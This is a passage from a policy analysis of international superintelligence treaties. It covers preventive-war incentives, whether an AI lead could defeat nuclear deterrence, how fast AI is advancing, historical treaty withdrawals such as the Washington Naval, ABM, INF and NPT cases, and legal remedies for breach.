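Suppose subjugation would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, so that it attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance of being subjugated. The rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to subjugate the rival. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of subjugation, so the rival attacks. If chips abroad, new laws and steady diplomacy reduced the chance that the United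 States would use its advantage this way to 30%, the total would fall to 9%. The rival would then not attack, even though it would still see a 30% chance that a dominant United States would subjugate it.

The rival in this example holds back because it thinks war would be worse than the risk, not because it trusts the treaty. It might decide differently as AI improved. If it put both of the first two chances at 90%, the total would rise to 24%, and the United States would have to bring the last chance down to about 12% to prevent an attack. The United States would therefore have to make its restraint more convincing as an American advantage looked more likely.

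But a rival might expect any American advantage to be temporary, because it hoped to catch up in AI or gain some other kind of strength. American restraint would then need to last only until the rival had done so. Chips held abroad for ten years could be enough for a rival that expected to catch up in eight.

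## How decisive an AI lead would be and how soon others would see it

The rival in that example had to guess whether a decisive advantage was possible. To gain one over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. Coates concludes, in a forthcoming manuscript that Patell and Guest cite, that the technical conditions for this make a decisive advantage unlikely, even for the only state with powerful AI.

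### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI's effect on this capability in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their argument at length in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could try to destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop any surviving missiles.

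The attack would have to be nearly perfect, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. As a made-up example, suppose the defender has a total of 60 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 60 is only about 55%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of more than 99.9% of destroying each one. Real failures would not be independent. A flaw in the tracking software could let a dozen launchers escape together, and the attacker might discover it only after attacking.

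### The case that AI could do it

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive, not physically impossible, and that a large AI lead could make one realistic by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to do six things:

- prevent the defender from launching as soon as its sensors report an attack
- find and destroy its submarines
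- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any surviving missiles
- overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale expects AI to make the equipment for tracking nuclear forces and intercepting missiles much cheaper to design and build. Radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, and lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow them. The same radar could find mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

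The argument depends on relative costs. If the attacker's interceptors cost $10 million each and the defender's missiles cost $1 million, the defender can always afford to build more missiles than the attacker can stop. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million. But Pimpale predicts a fall of only about tenfold, which would bring the two prices level.

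Even a tenfold fall in costs looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's own evidence. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to eliminate at least two-thirds of production costs. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible in production too, because it includes a good deal of office work and many parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

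*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* bases its argument on speed rather than cost. Military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for nuclear powers to protect their arsenals in time. A government that automated military research might get years or decades ahead before its rivals could respond.

### The case that it could not

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says that for a lead to be decisive, AI would have to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely unless AI can also control people's minds. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. An AI system could run simulations, but its operators would have no good way to check the odds it gave them.

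The defender could also keep changing its tactics. It could choose routes by tossing a coin, or move missile submarines into Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. A country can hang netting over its roads, build decoy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. If an attack destroyed the British government, the country's submarine commanders would open a "letter of last resort", which may order them to retaliate.

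Pimpale replies that a defender that only builds more silos may spend more on each one than the attacker spends to defeat it. This is a serious problem for a defender that relies on silos, but the reply does not address netting and decoys, which are very cheap. The attacker also has to build a worldwide system of satellites, drones and interceptors before it can use its advantage. Fearon therefore has the better argument for now, at least where the defender has a varied arsenal and time to adapt it.

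Winter-Levy's case is weakest on timing. He says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If AI went from below human level to far above it within months, a temporary window for attack could open, though he expects political and bureaucratic delays to remain. He also describes a disagreement over how complete a strike must be. Many academics think an attack that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would still be disastrous for the attacker, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that shared this assumption might threaten war even if it couldn't disarm its rival completely.

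Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" among five security problems that AGI could cause. Fearon thinks such weapons are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack, but Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. The Institute for Law & AI warns that states might take great risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Belief in a decisive advantage could therefore cause a war even if the advantage turned out to be impossible.

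### What nuclear weapons would not protect

Fearon's argument applies mainly to states that have nuclear weapons. Of the nine founders in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", only the United States and the United Kingdom have them. The others rely largely on American protection, which would not help them against the United States.

Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon argues that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares about the issue as on its conventional strength. China might well run a high risk of nuclear war to avoid conquest, but it would hardly do so to recover its share of an AI project's profits.

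A leading state could therefore break a power-sharing treaty without a full decisive strategic advantage. This supports the sceptics' view that such a treaty would not hold, but it makes the consequences of the treaty's collapse less severe. A nuclear-armed rival would lose what the treaty had promised but keep its independence, so it would have less reason to start a preventive war.

### How large the leads are today

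Finke cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American models are seven months ahead of China's. The estimate does not measure how many copies of its models each country could run or how quickly its armed forces could use them.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed models. Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, so other countries need not be much further behind than that. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But companies may stop publishing the weights of their best models, particularly if governments come to see those models as decisive.

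Analysts disagree about whether a lead of this size could matter. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a very advanced system might give its owner dominance over countries with today's AI, but not over those only slightly behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion. These views are compatible, because a lead of a few months is a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. If progress became twice as fast in both countries, a state seven months behind would trail by what used to be fourteen months of progress.

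### How fast AI is improving

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models.

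The 46% does not mean that research is going 46% faster. If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and agents did 46% of them without taking up any time, the researcher would finish in 54% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. In practice, people still have to choose the tasks, check the results and wait for experiments to run, though agents can also try ideas that nobody would have had time for.

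A much larger figure comes from pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation organisation METR. The models' loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

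There are good reasons to doubt that this means AI's abilities accelerated sevenfold. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Two broad capability indices do not show the same break in trend. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

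The acceleration in loss may also be temporary. In the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. That would explain the timing even if AI had not contributed, and the faster rate would not last.

Broader measures suggest a smaller change. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic then caught up, so at least between companies, a faster pace has not produced a lasting lead.

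Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, later said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if improvements have become harder to find and AI's help is offsetting that difficulty.

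None of these figures measures military power. A model that predicts code better may be no better at tracking submarines, and an agent that can monitor a training run cannot build a satellite. Even with a brilliant weapon design, a country still has to manufacture the weapon and train its armed forces to use it.

### Whether outsiders would notice

Leading laboratories have unreleased models, so a comparison of public models could miss a sudden lead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures are more urgent.

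OpenAI's loss began falling faster in about February 2026, but the company did not publish the data until 22 November. The public therefore learned of the acceleration about nine months late, a delay longer than the estimated American lead over China. Outsiders could test the models OpenAI released in the meantime, but testing is becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

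A government with good spies might learn of another country's AI lead early. Delaney thinks American security is probably too weak to stop China from tracking technical work inside American AI projects. Smaller parties to a treaty would know less, and a project with better security could hide more from everyone.

Some military uses of AI are easier to see than others. Winter-Levy notes that the United States could use AI to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not know that it had become much better at finding their launchers. Those rivals would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile shield. Pimpale's route to a disarming strike needs a lot of such construction, and the first satellite in the planned American radar constellation will not launch until 2028. Rivals would probably have years of warning about the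 whole system, even if they missed an important improvement in its software.

### Four months, twelve months and the pace of AI

The table shows how much progress would occur during each of the two notice periods at different speeds, measured in months at the earlier pace. The last row uses METR's figure for pretraining loss, so it is closer to an extreme case than a forecast of AI's abilities.

| Speed compared with the earlier pace | Seven-month lead | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
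|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Twice as fast | 14 | 8 | 24 |
| 7.1 times as fast | 50 | 28 | 85 |

If the remaining parties can keep developing AI, a rival seven months behind could reach the leader's starting point during a twelve-month notice period, but not during a four-month one. The leader would have advanced further by then unless the treaty made it stop. If a joint project kept training during the notice period, a longer period could therefore let the departing state leave with a much stronger system. Under a halt treaty, the training limits would apply until the notice period ended, so the figures matter mainly for what would happen afterwards.

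Four months' notice of withdrawal could be enough for a nuclear power to disperse its launchers and put up decoys, but even twelve months would be too short to design and build new submarines. Other states can start adapting long before anyone gives notice if a decisive advantage requires years of visible construction. They may get no such warning of an advantage that comes mainly from software, because the leading state could wait to announce its withdrawal until an unreleased model had given it the lead it wanted.

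Regular reporting might solve that problem, though a longer notice period would not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish the data outsiders need to judge whether an intelligence explosion is coming. A treaty could require members to give inspectors such data while training a model. The reports would have to cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining loss. Otherwise, a state could make a gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3 with little change in its reported loss.

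## What past treaty withdrawals show

Treaty drafters use notice periods and reporting duties to keep a strong state from leaving suddenly. Strong states have left several treaties that had these terms, so there is some evidence about how well the terms work.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%, had any withdrawals. Many of the withdrawals were friendly. Under some labour and shipping treaties, for instance, a state leaves the old version automatically when it ratifies the new one.

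Cases where one state leaves and the others stay bound are a better guide to an AI treaty. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) identified 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010, about one for every 130 ratifications. Of the 222 that were the first from their treaty, only nine (4%) were from security treaties, which made up 9% of the treaties. The data leave out states that stopped complying without formally leaving, and treaties between two states, which include most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

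*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found that 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AI project, which has no withdrawal clause, is therefore less unusual than it may look. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a later sample. Only 13 agreements in that sample, about 6%, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date.

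Withdrawal clauses most often require twelve or six months' notice, according to Helfer, so MIRI's twelve-month notice period is quite ordinary for a treaty. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) points out that more than half of the notice periods in Koremenos's sample differ from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. Most clauses do not require a state to give reasons for withdrawing, though those in arms control treaties are the main exception.

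### Whether easy exit helps or harms a treaty

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments don't know how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join if they can leave easily, and they may accept stricter duties than they otherwise would. A government that can leave openly also has less reason to stay and cheat in secret.

A state with an easy exit can leave as soon as the treaty becomes inconvenient. The other members know this, so they have less reason to spend money and political effort on complying. This matters a great deal for a halt treaty, because a government that has closed its laboratories cannot quickly reopen them if its rival leaves. Helfer concludes that negotiators need exit terms strict enough to deter opportunists, but not so strict that states refuse to join or choose to break the treaty rather than leave it.

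Some evidence suggests that long notice periods for withdrawal do not deter states from joining a treaty. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. This is probably because each state wants protection against others leaving and free-riding. However, waiting an extra year to leave a fisheries agreement usually does a state little harm. In a race for superintelligence, an extra year could decide who wins, so a leading state would probably resist a long notice period much more strongly.

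### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (the largest warships), Japan could have 315,000, and France and Italy could have 175,000 each. According to the treaty's text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), it would last at least until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice.

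On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for leaving at the end of 1936. Hirosi Saito explained in his note to the American government, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to abolish the treaty's ratios for naval strength. Japan had asked the other parties to give notice jointly, which would have made the ending look like a common decision, but none agreed. According to a Japanese statement in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, warships, aircraft and other weapons had developed so much that unequal limits no longer protected the country. A party to an AI treaty could similarly argue that algorithms had improved so much that the treaty's limits no longer protected it.

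Time magazine wrote that all the world had long expected Japan's 1934 notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. In *Statement by the Secretary of State* (U.S. State Department, 1934), Cordell Hull expressed regret, accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and pointed out that the limits would still apply for two years, which left time to negotiate. The parties met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the next month because the others would not accept equal fleets.

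In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, which its designers had worked on during the notice period. But Japan's notice had also freed the United States, whose industry was far larger, from the treaty's limits. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70%. Japan might have done better under the ratio it had rejected, since the treaty had restrained the one rival that could easily outbuild it.

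### North Korea, Iran and the NPT

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993. International inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and had asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea objected to this request and to American military exercises with South Korea. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks. On 11 June, a day before the treaty's three-month notice period ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The notice period gave other states time to negotiate, and North Korea won concessions by threatening to leave.

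That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty the next day, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argued it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many other parties rejected this argument, and as Finke notes, the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the NPT. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

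No other state has withdrawn from the NPT, but Iran is discussing it. In September 2026 an Iranian member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that after two rounds of attacks on the country, membership brought only harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that higher officials had given instructions not to leave, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Nine days later a deputy speaker said that parliament would consider the proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that in November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand". On 23 November the chairman of the national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's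 leaders decided to leave, which they had not yet done, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

Ardestani also said that Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could do the country further harm. A state that followed this advice would breach the treaty first and give notice only once it no longer feared the response. The leading state in a superintelligence treaty would have the same incentive.

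### Three nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the government from defending Americans against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Cold War. Vladimir Putin said the decision was a mistake but did not threaten Russia's security. During the notice period the two governments signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads.

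Russia's response was mild at first. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons designed to evade American defences, which he presented as a response to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the full consequences of leaving the treaty may have taken 16 years to appear.

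Members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he needed Congress's consent to withdraw. A court dismissed the case, partly because it considered the dispute political, according to University of Michigan Law School's *Treaty Exit*. By contrast, a South African court ordered the government in 2017 to revoke its notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it. A leading state could reassure its treaty partners by passing a law that requires its legislature's consent to leave. Congress passed such a law in 2023 to stop presidents from leaving NATO on their own.

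The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a forbidden cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had many such missiles. Russia denied the breach and suspended its own participation. The NATO allies backed the United States, and the treaty ended in August. An AI treaty could face both problems at once if one party suspected another of cheating while a non-party developed AI freely.

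New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Either party could withdraw with three months' notice, but in February 2023 Russia instead announced that it was "suspending" its participation, a step the treaty did not provide for. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine and alleged that the United States was not complying. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used.

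Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the warhead limits. It escaped the duties it disliked without giving notice of withdrawal, while the United States remained bound by the limits. In a joint AI project, a leading state might similarly keep its seat and votes on the board but shut out the inspectors. The others would have to tolerate this or end an agreement that still benefited them.

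### The European withdrawals from the landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. They feared Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. The convention requires six months' notice and a full explanation, and the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The UN and the Red Cross criticised the decision, but the five states faced no obvious material penalty, and about 160 states stayed in the convention.

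Finke recommends a short notice period for much the same situation, in which members fear an outsider the treaty does not restrain. The five departures also came close together, and MIRI fears that members would leave a halt treaty in similarly quick succession once one important member left.

A state at war cannot leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, until the war ends. The drafters included this rule to keep the ban in force when states most want to use mines. In July 2025 Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, announced that it was suspending the convention, and several parties objected that the text did not allow this. Ukraine thought its survival was at stake and stopped complying despite the rule. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might respond the same way to strict exit terms in an AI treaty.

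### Whether the clauses delayed anyone

| Withdrawal | Notice | Legal release | First open step beyond the old limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | December 1934 | December 1936 | Began an oversized battleship 10 months later |
| United States, ABM Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | Began building missile silos in Alaska 2 days later |
| North Korea, NPT | January 2003 | The next day, by its own account | Tested a nuclear weapon after 3 years and 9 months |
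| United States, INF Treaty | February 2019 | August 2019 | Tested a missile 16 days later |

The United States followed the required timetable in both withdrawals, but it had done some of the work leading to the forbidden steps before it was free to take them. Similarly, under a treaty that banned only large training runs, a departing state could build data centres and improve its algorithms during the notice period, then start training on the day it was released. MIRI's research restrictions and disarmament terms would leave much less room for such preparation.

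The Paris Agreement on climate delayed withdrawal most successfully, by barring it for the first three years and then requiring a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. His successor rejoined, so the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, and the exit took effect a year later. A long delay can therefore help when the next government may want to stay. But AI could change a great deal in the three and a half years that the first exit took.

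Drafters can also write duties that continue after a state leaves. Helfer notes that many investment treaties between two states protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. These clauses are a precedent for an AI treaty that forbids a state from attacking its former partners for ten years after it leaves. But investors can usually take a government to arbitration and try to seize its assets abroad, while the former partners of a dominant state might have no comparable remedy.

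### Whether the others had warning

States usually hear about a withdrawal long before the formal notice. Schmidt observes that political posturing, negotiations or threats often come first and few exits are unexpected. Trump announced his plan to leave the INF Treaty more than three months before the United States gave notice. Defence ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine ban in March 2025, before their countries gave notice, so in both cases the notices mainly gave the other parties the exact date.

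The formal procedure gave no useful warning when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 or when Russia suspended New START in 2023. The clearest signal in North Korea's case was its expulsion of inspectors about ten days before the announcement, and Russia had blocked inspections for months before its suspension. Parties to an AI treaty should therefore treat blocked inspections or a missing report as the start of an exit and decide in advance how to respond, because formal notice might come weeks later or not at all.

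Those warnings came from public politics or from visible obstruction of inspectors, and a leading state with a secret model might give neither.

### What leaving cost

To measure the diplomatic harm of withdrawal, Schmidt compared how often other states joined treaties that the departing state already belonged to, before and after it left. Over the next seven years, states still in the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than similar states outside it. For a typical abandoned treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, which suggests that the decline comes from damaged relations with former partners and not from a worldwide loss of reputation.

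The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more attention, and exits from economic and security treaties also damaged co-operation on other subjects. Only nine of the exits were from security treaties, so the average is weak evidence about arms control. It also counts only formal treaties, so it would not reflect an arms race or a lost chance to buy chips.

Losing 8% of future ratifications would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage. But if only former treaty partners react to a withdrawal, a leading state would lose more by leaving a treaty that includes its main trading partners and chip suppliers than by leaving one with only its rivals, at least while it still needs those partners and suppliers.

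### Strong leavers and weak ones

Powerful states have often used withdrawal to get better terms. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and stopped funding them. It later rejoined both. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities together left the old world trade agreement and ratified a new one as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package or lose their place in the trading system.

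Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that when economically powerful states leave international organisations, the organisations seem more likely to survive, often because they reform or the state returns. Schmidt found that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but hinders reform of other treaties. These results are mildly encouraging for organisations but much less so for their weaker members, because the reforms may give the powerful state what it wanted when it left. If the United States left a joint AI project, the other members might win it back by giving up their keys or votes.

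Weak states have had a harder time leaving treaties. In 1971 Senegal tried to leave two conventions on the law of the sea, which it said favoured richer countries, but Britain refused to accept that it could. North Korea apparently accepted that it could not leave the UN treaty on civil and political rights, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the treaty. Its exit from the NPT eventually led to far heavier sanctions than anything the United States faced for leaving the ABM or INF treaties, though North Korea had also built nuclear weapons and disputed the notice rules, so the comparison is partly unfair. The small European states that left the landmine ban had powerful allies and suffered little, so a state's allies may matter as much as its own strength.

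A strong state can also make others leave. In the 2000s the European Union told countries applying for membership to end their investment treaties with the United States, though it later let them amend the treaties instead. Helfer calls this "forced exit". A state with superintelligence could offer new medicines or military protection only to governments that left a rival AI treaty. The treaty could then lose most of its members without the leading state breaking any promise.

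### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

Leaving did not give any of these states the power to ignore all the others. Japan's notice of withdrawal also freed other countries to rearm, and Japan later lost a war against them. North Korea got nuclear weapons but still depends heavily on China. The closest parallel to a leading state is the United States in 2002, when it had no military equal. It gave full notice and negotiated a new agreement with Russia during the notice period, which suggests that a dominant state may choose to leave politely. But Russia could still have destroyed American cities, even after the United States built missile defences.

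The low rate of withdrawal is also poor evidence that a superintelligence treaty would last. Governments mostly sign treaties they expect to want to keep, and can refuse terms that would be too burdensome. None of these treaties required a party to give up a chance to dominate the world, so they don't show how often a government would give one up.

The other parties also had time to adapt. Japan gave notice seven years before the *Yamato* entered service, and North Korea withdrew almost four years before its first nuclear test. A state leaving a treaty on superintelligence might already have the finished system when it gave notice, and the other parties would then have only the notice period to respond.

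## Whether the remaining parties could enforce the treaty

The remaining parties' lawful options in that time depend on whether the leading state has withdrawn from the treaty or breached it. Suppose that in the five-state case it builds a new system, breaches the treaty by refusing to place the system under the common board, and says nothing about leaving. The other four governments want to make it comply, or at least to end their own obligations to it.

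### Suspending the treaty

Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state commits a "material breach" if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Keeping the system from the board would clearly qualify, but filing a report late probably would not.

The other four could agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only between themselves and the leading state. A party specially affected by the breach could suspend the treaty between itself and the leading state without the others' agreement. If one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, any of them may suspend its own obligations entirely. The usual example is a breach of a disarmament treaty, and a breach of a halt treaty would be another.

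Suspension puts pressure on a state that still wants what the treaty gives it. Under a treaty on shared control, the four could stop supplying the leading state with data, staff and chips. Under a halt treaty, their main duty is not to build superintelligence, so if one state races, suspending that duty would legally free the others to race too. MIRI warns that states with their own chips might do that if they doubted anyone could stop the first project.

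The procedure is slow. As with a change of circumstances, the other parties normally have three months to object. If the leading state objects and the parties do not settle the dispute within another twelve months, any party can request conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. A party could instead stop performing at once and give its reasons when the leading state complained, but this would be legally risky. Waiting is also risky, because a party that knows of a breach and carries on as normal can lose the right to invoke it.

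### Countermeasures and embargoes

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another state's assets in violation of an investment treaty. An injured state may use one to press a wrongdoer to comply. Under the International Law Commission's (2001) articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, temporary, and as reversible as possible, and it may not involve force.

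The response can concern a different subject from the breach. When France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London, the United States suspended all Air France flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal found this proportionate. The four governments could therefore answer a breach about AI by suspending duties under a fishing or aviation agreement. They would find sabotage much harder to defend because, unlike a freeze on a bank account, the destruction of model weights cannot be reversed.

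A government that took countermeasures, such as freezing the leading state's assets, would itself be breaking the law if that state turned out not to have breached the treaty. Evidence about AI is often poor enough to make this risk a serious deterrent. The Commission also called countermeasures by uninjured states "controversial", so drafters should specify that a breach injures every party.

Embargoes and similar measures are easier to justify. A state may cut off voluntary aid, limit diplomatic contact or refuse to sell chips without proving any breach, unless it has promised otherwise. Trade agreements contain many such promises, though they usually have exceptions for national security.

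### Courts and the Security Council

The International Court of Justice could rule on whether a party had breached the treaty, but only if both sides had accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. The Convention's conciliation procedure would not bind them either, since the United States never ratified the Convention and China opted out of that article when it joined. A superintelligence treaty would need its own clause on disputes, with deadlines of weeks.

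Even a clear judgment might change little. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the ruling.

The UN Security Council has the broadest legal powers. If it finds a threat to peace, it can require every state to apply sanctions, or authorise force, even if no state has breached a treaty or launched an armed attack. It could act against a leading state that had no veto and no permanent member willing to use one on its behalf, but the two states most likely to lead each have a veto.

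### What a lawful withdrawal takes away

If the leading state leaves by the book, it has done nothing wrong, so countermeasures have no wrongful act to answer.

| Response | After a breach | After a lawful withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop performing duties owed to the leading state | Yes, under Article 60 | Yes, because they end with its membership |
| Stop performing duties owed to one another | Sometimes, under Article 60 | Only by withdrawing too, or by agreement |
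| Countermeasures | Yes | Only for earlier breaches or breaches of surviving duties |
| Embargoes that break no promise | Yes | Yes |
| Bringing a legal claim | If the treaty provides for it | Only over earlier breaches or surviving duties |
| Security Council action | Yes, unless vetoed | Yes, unless vetoed |

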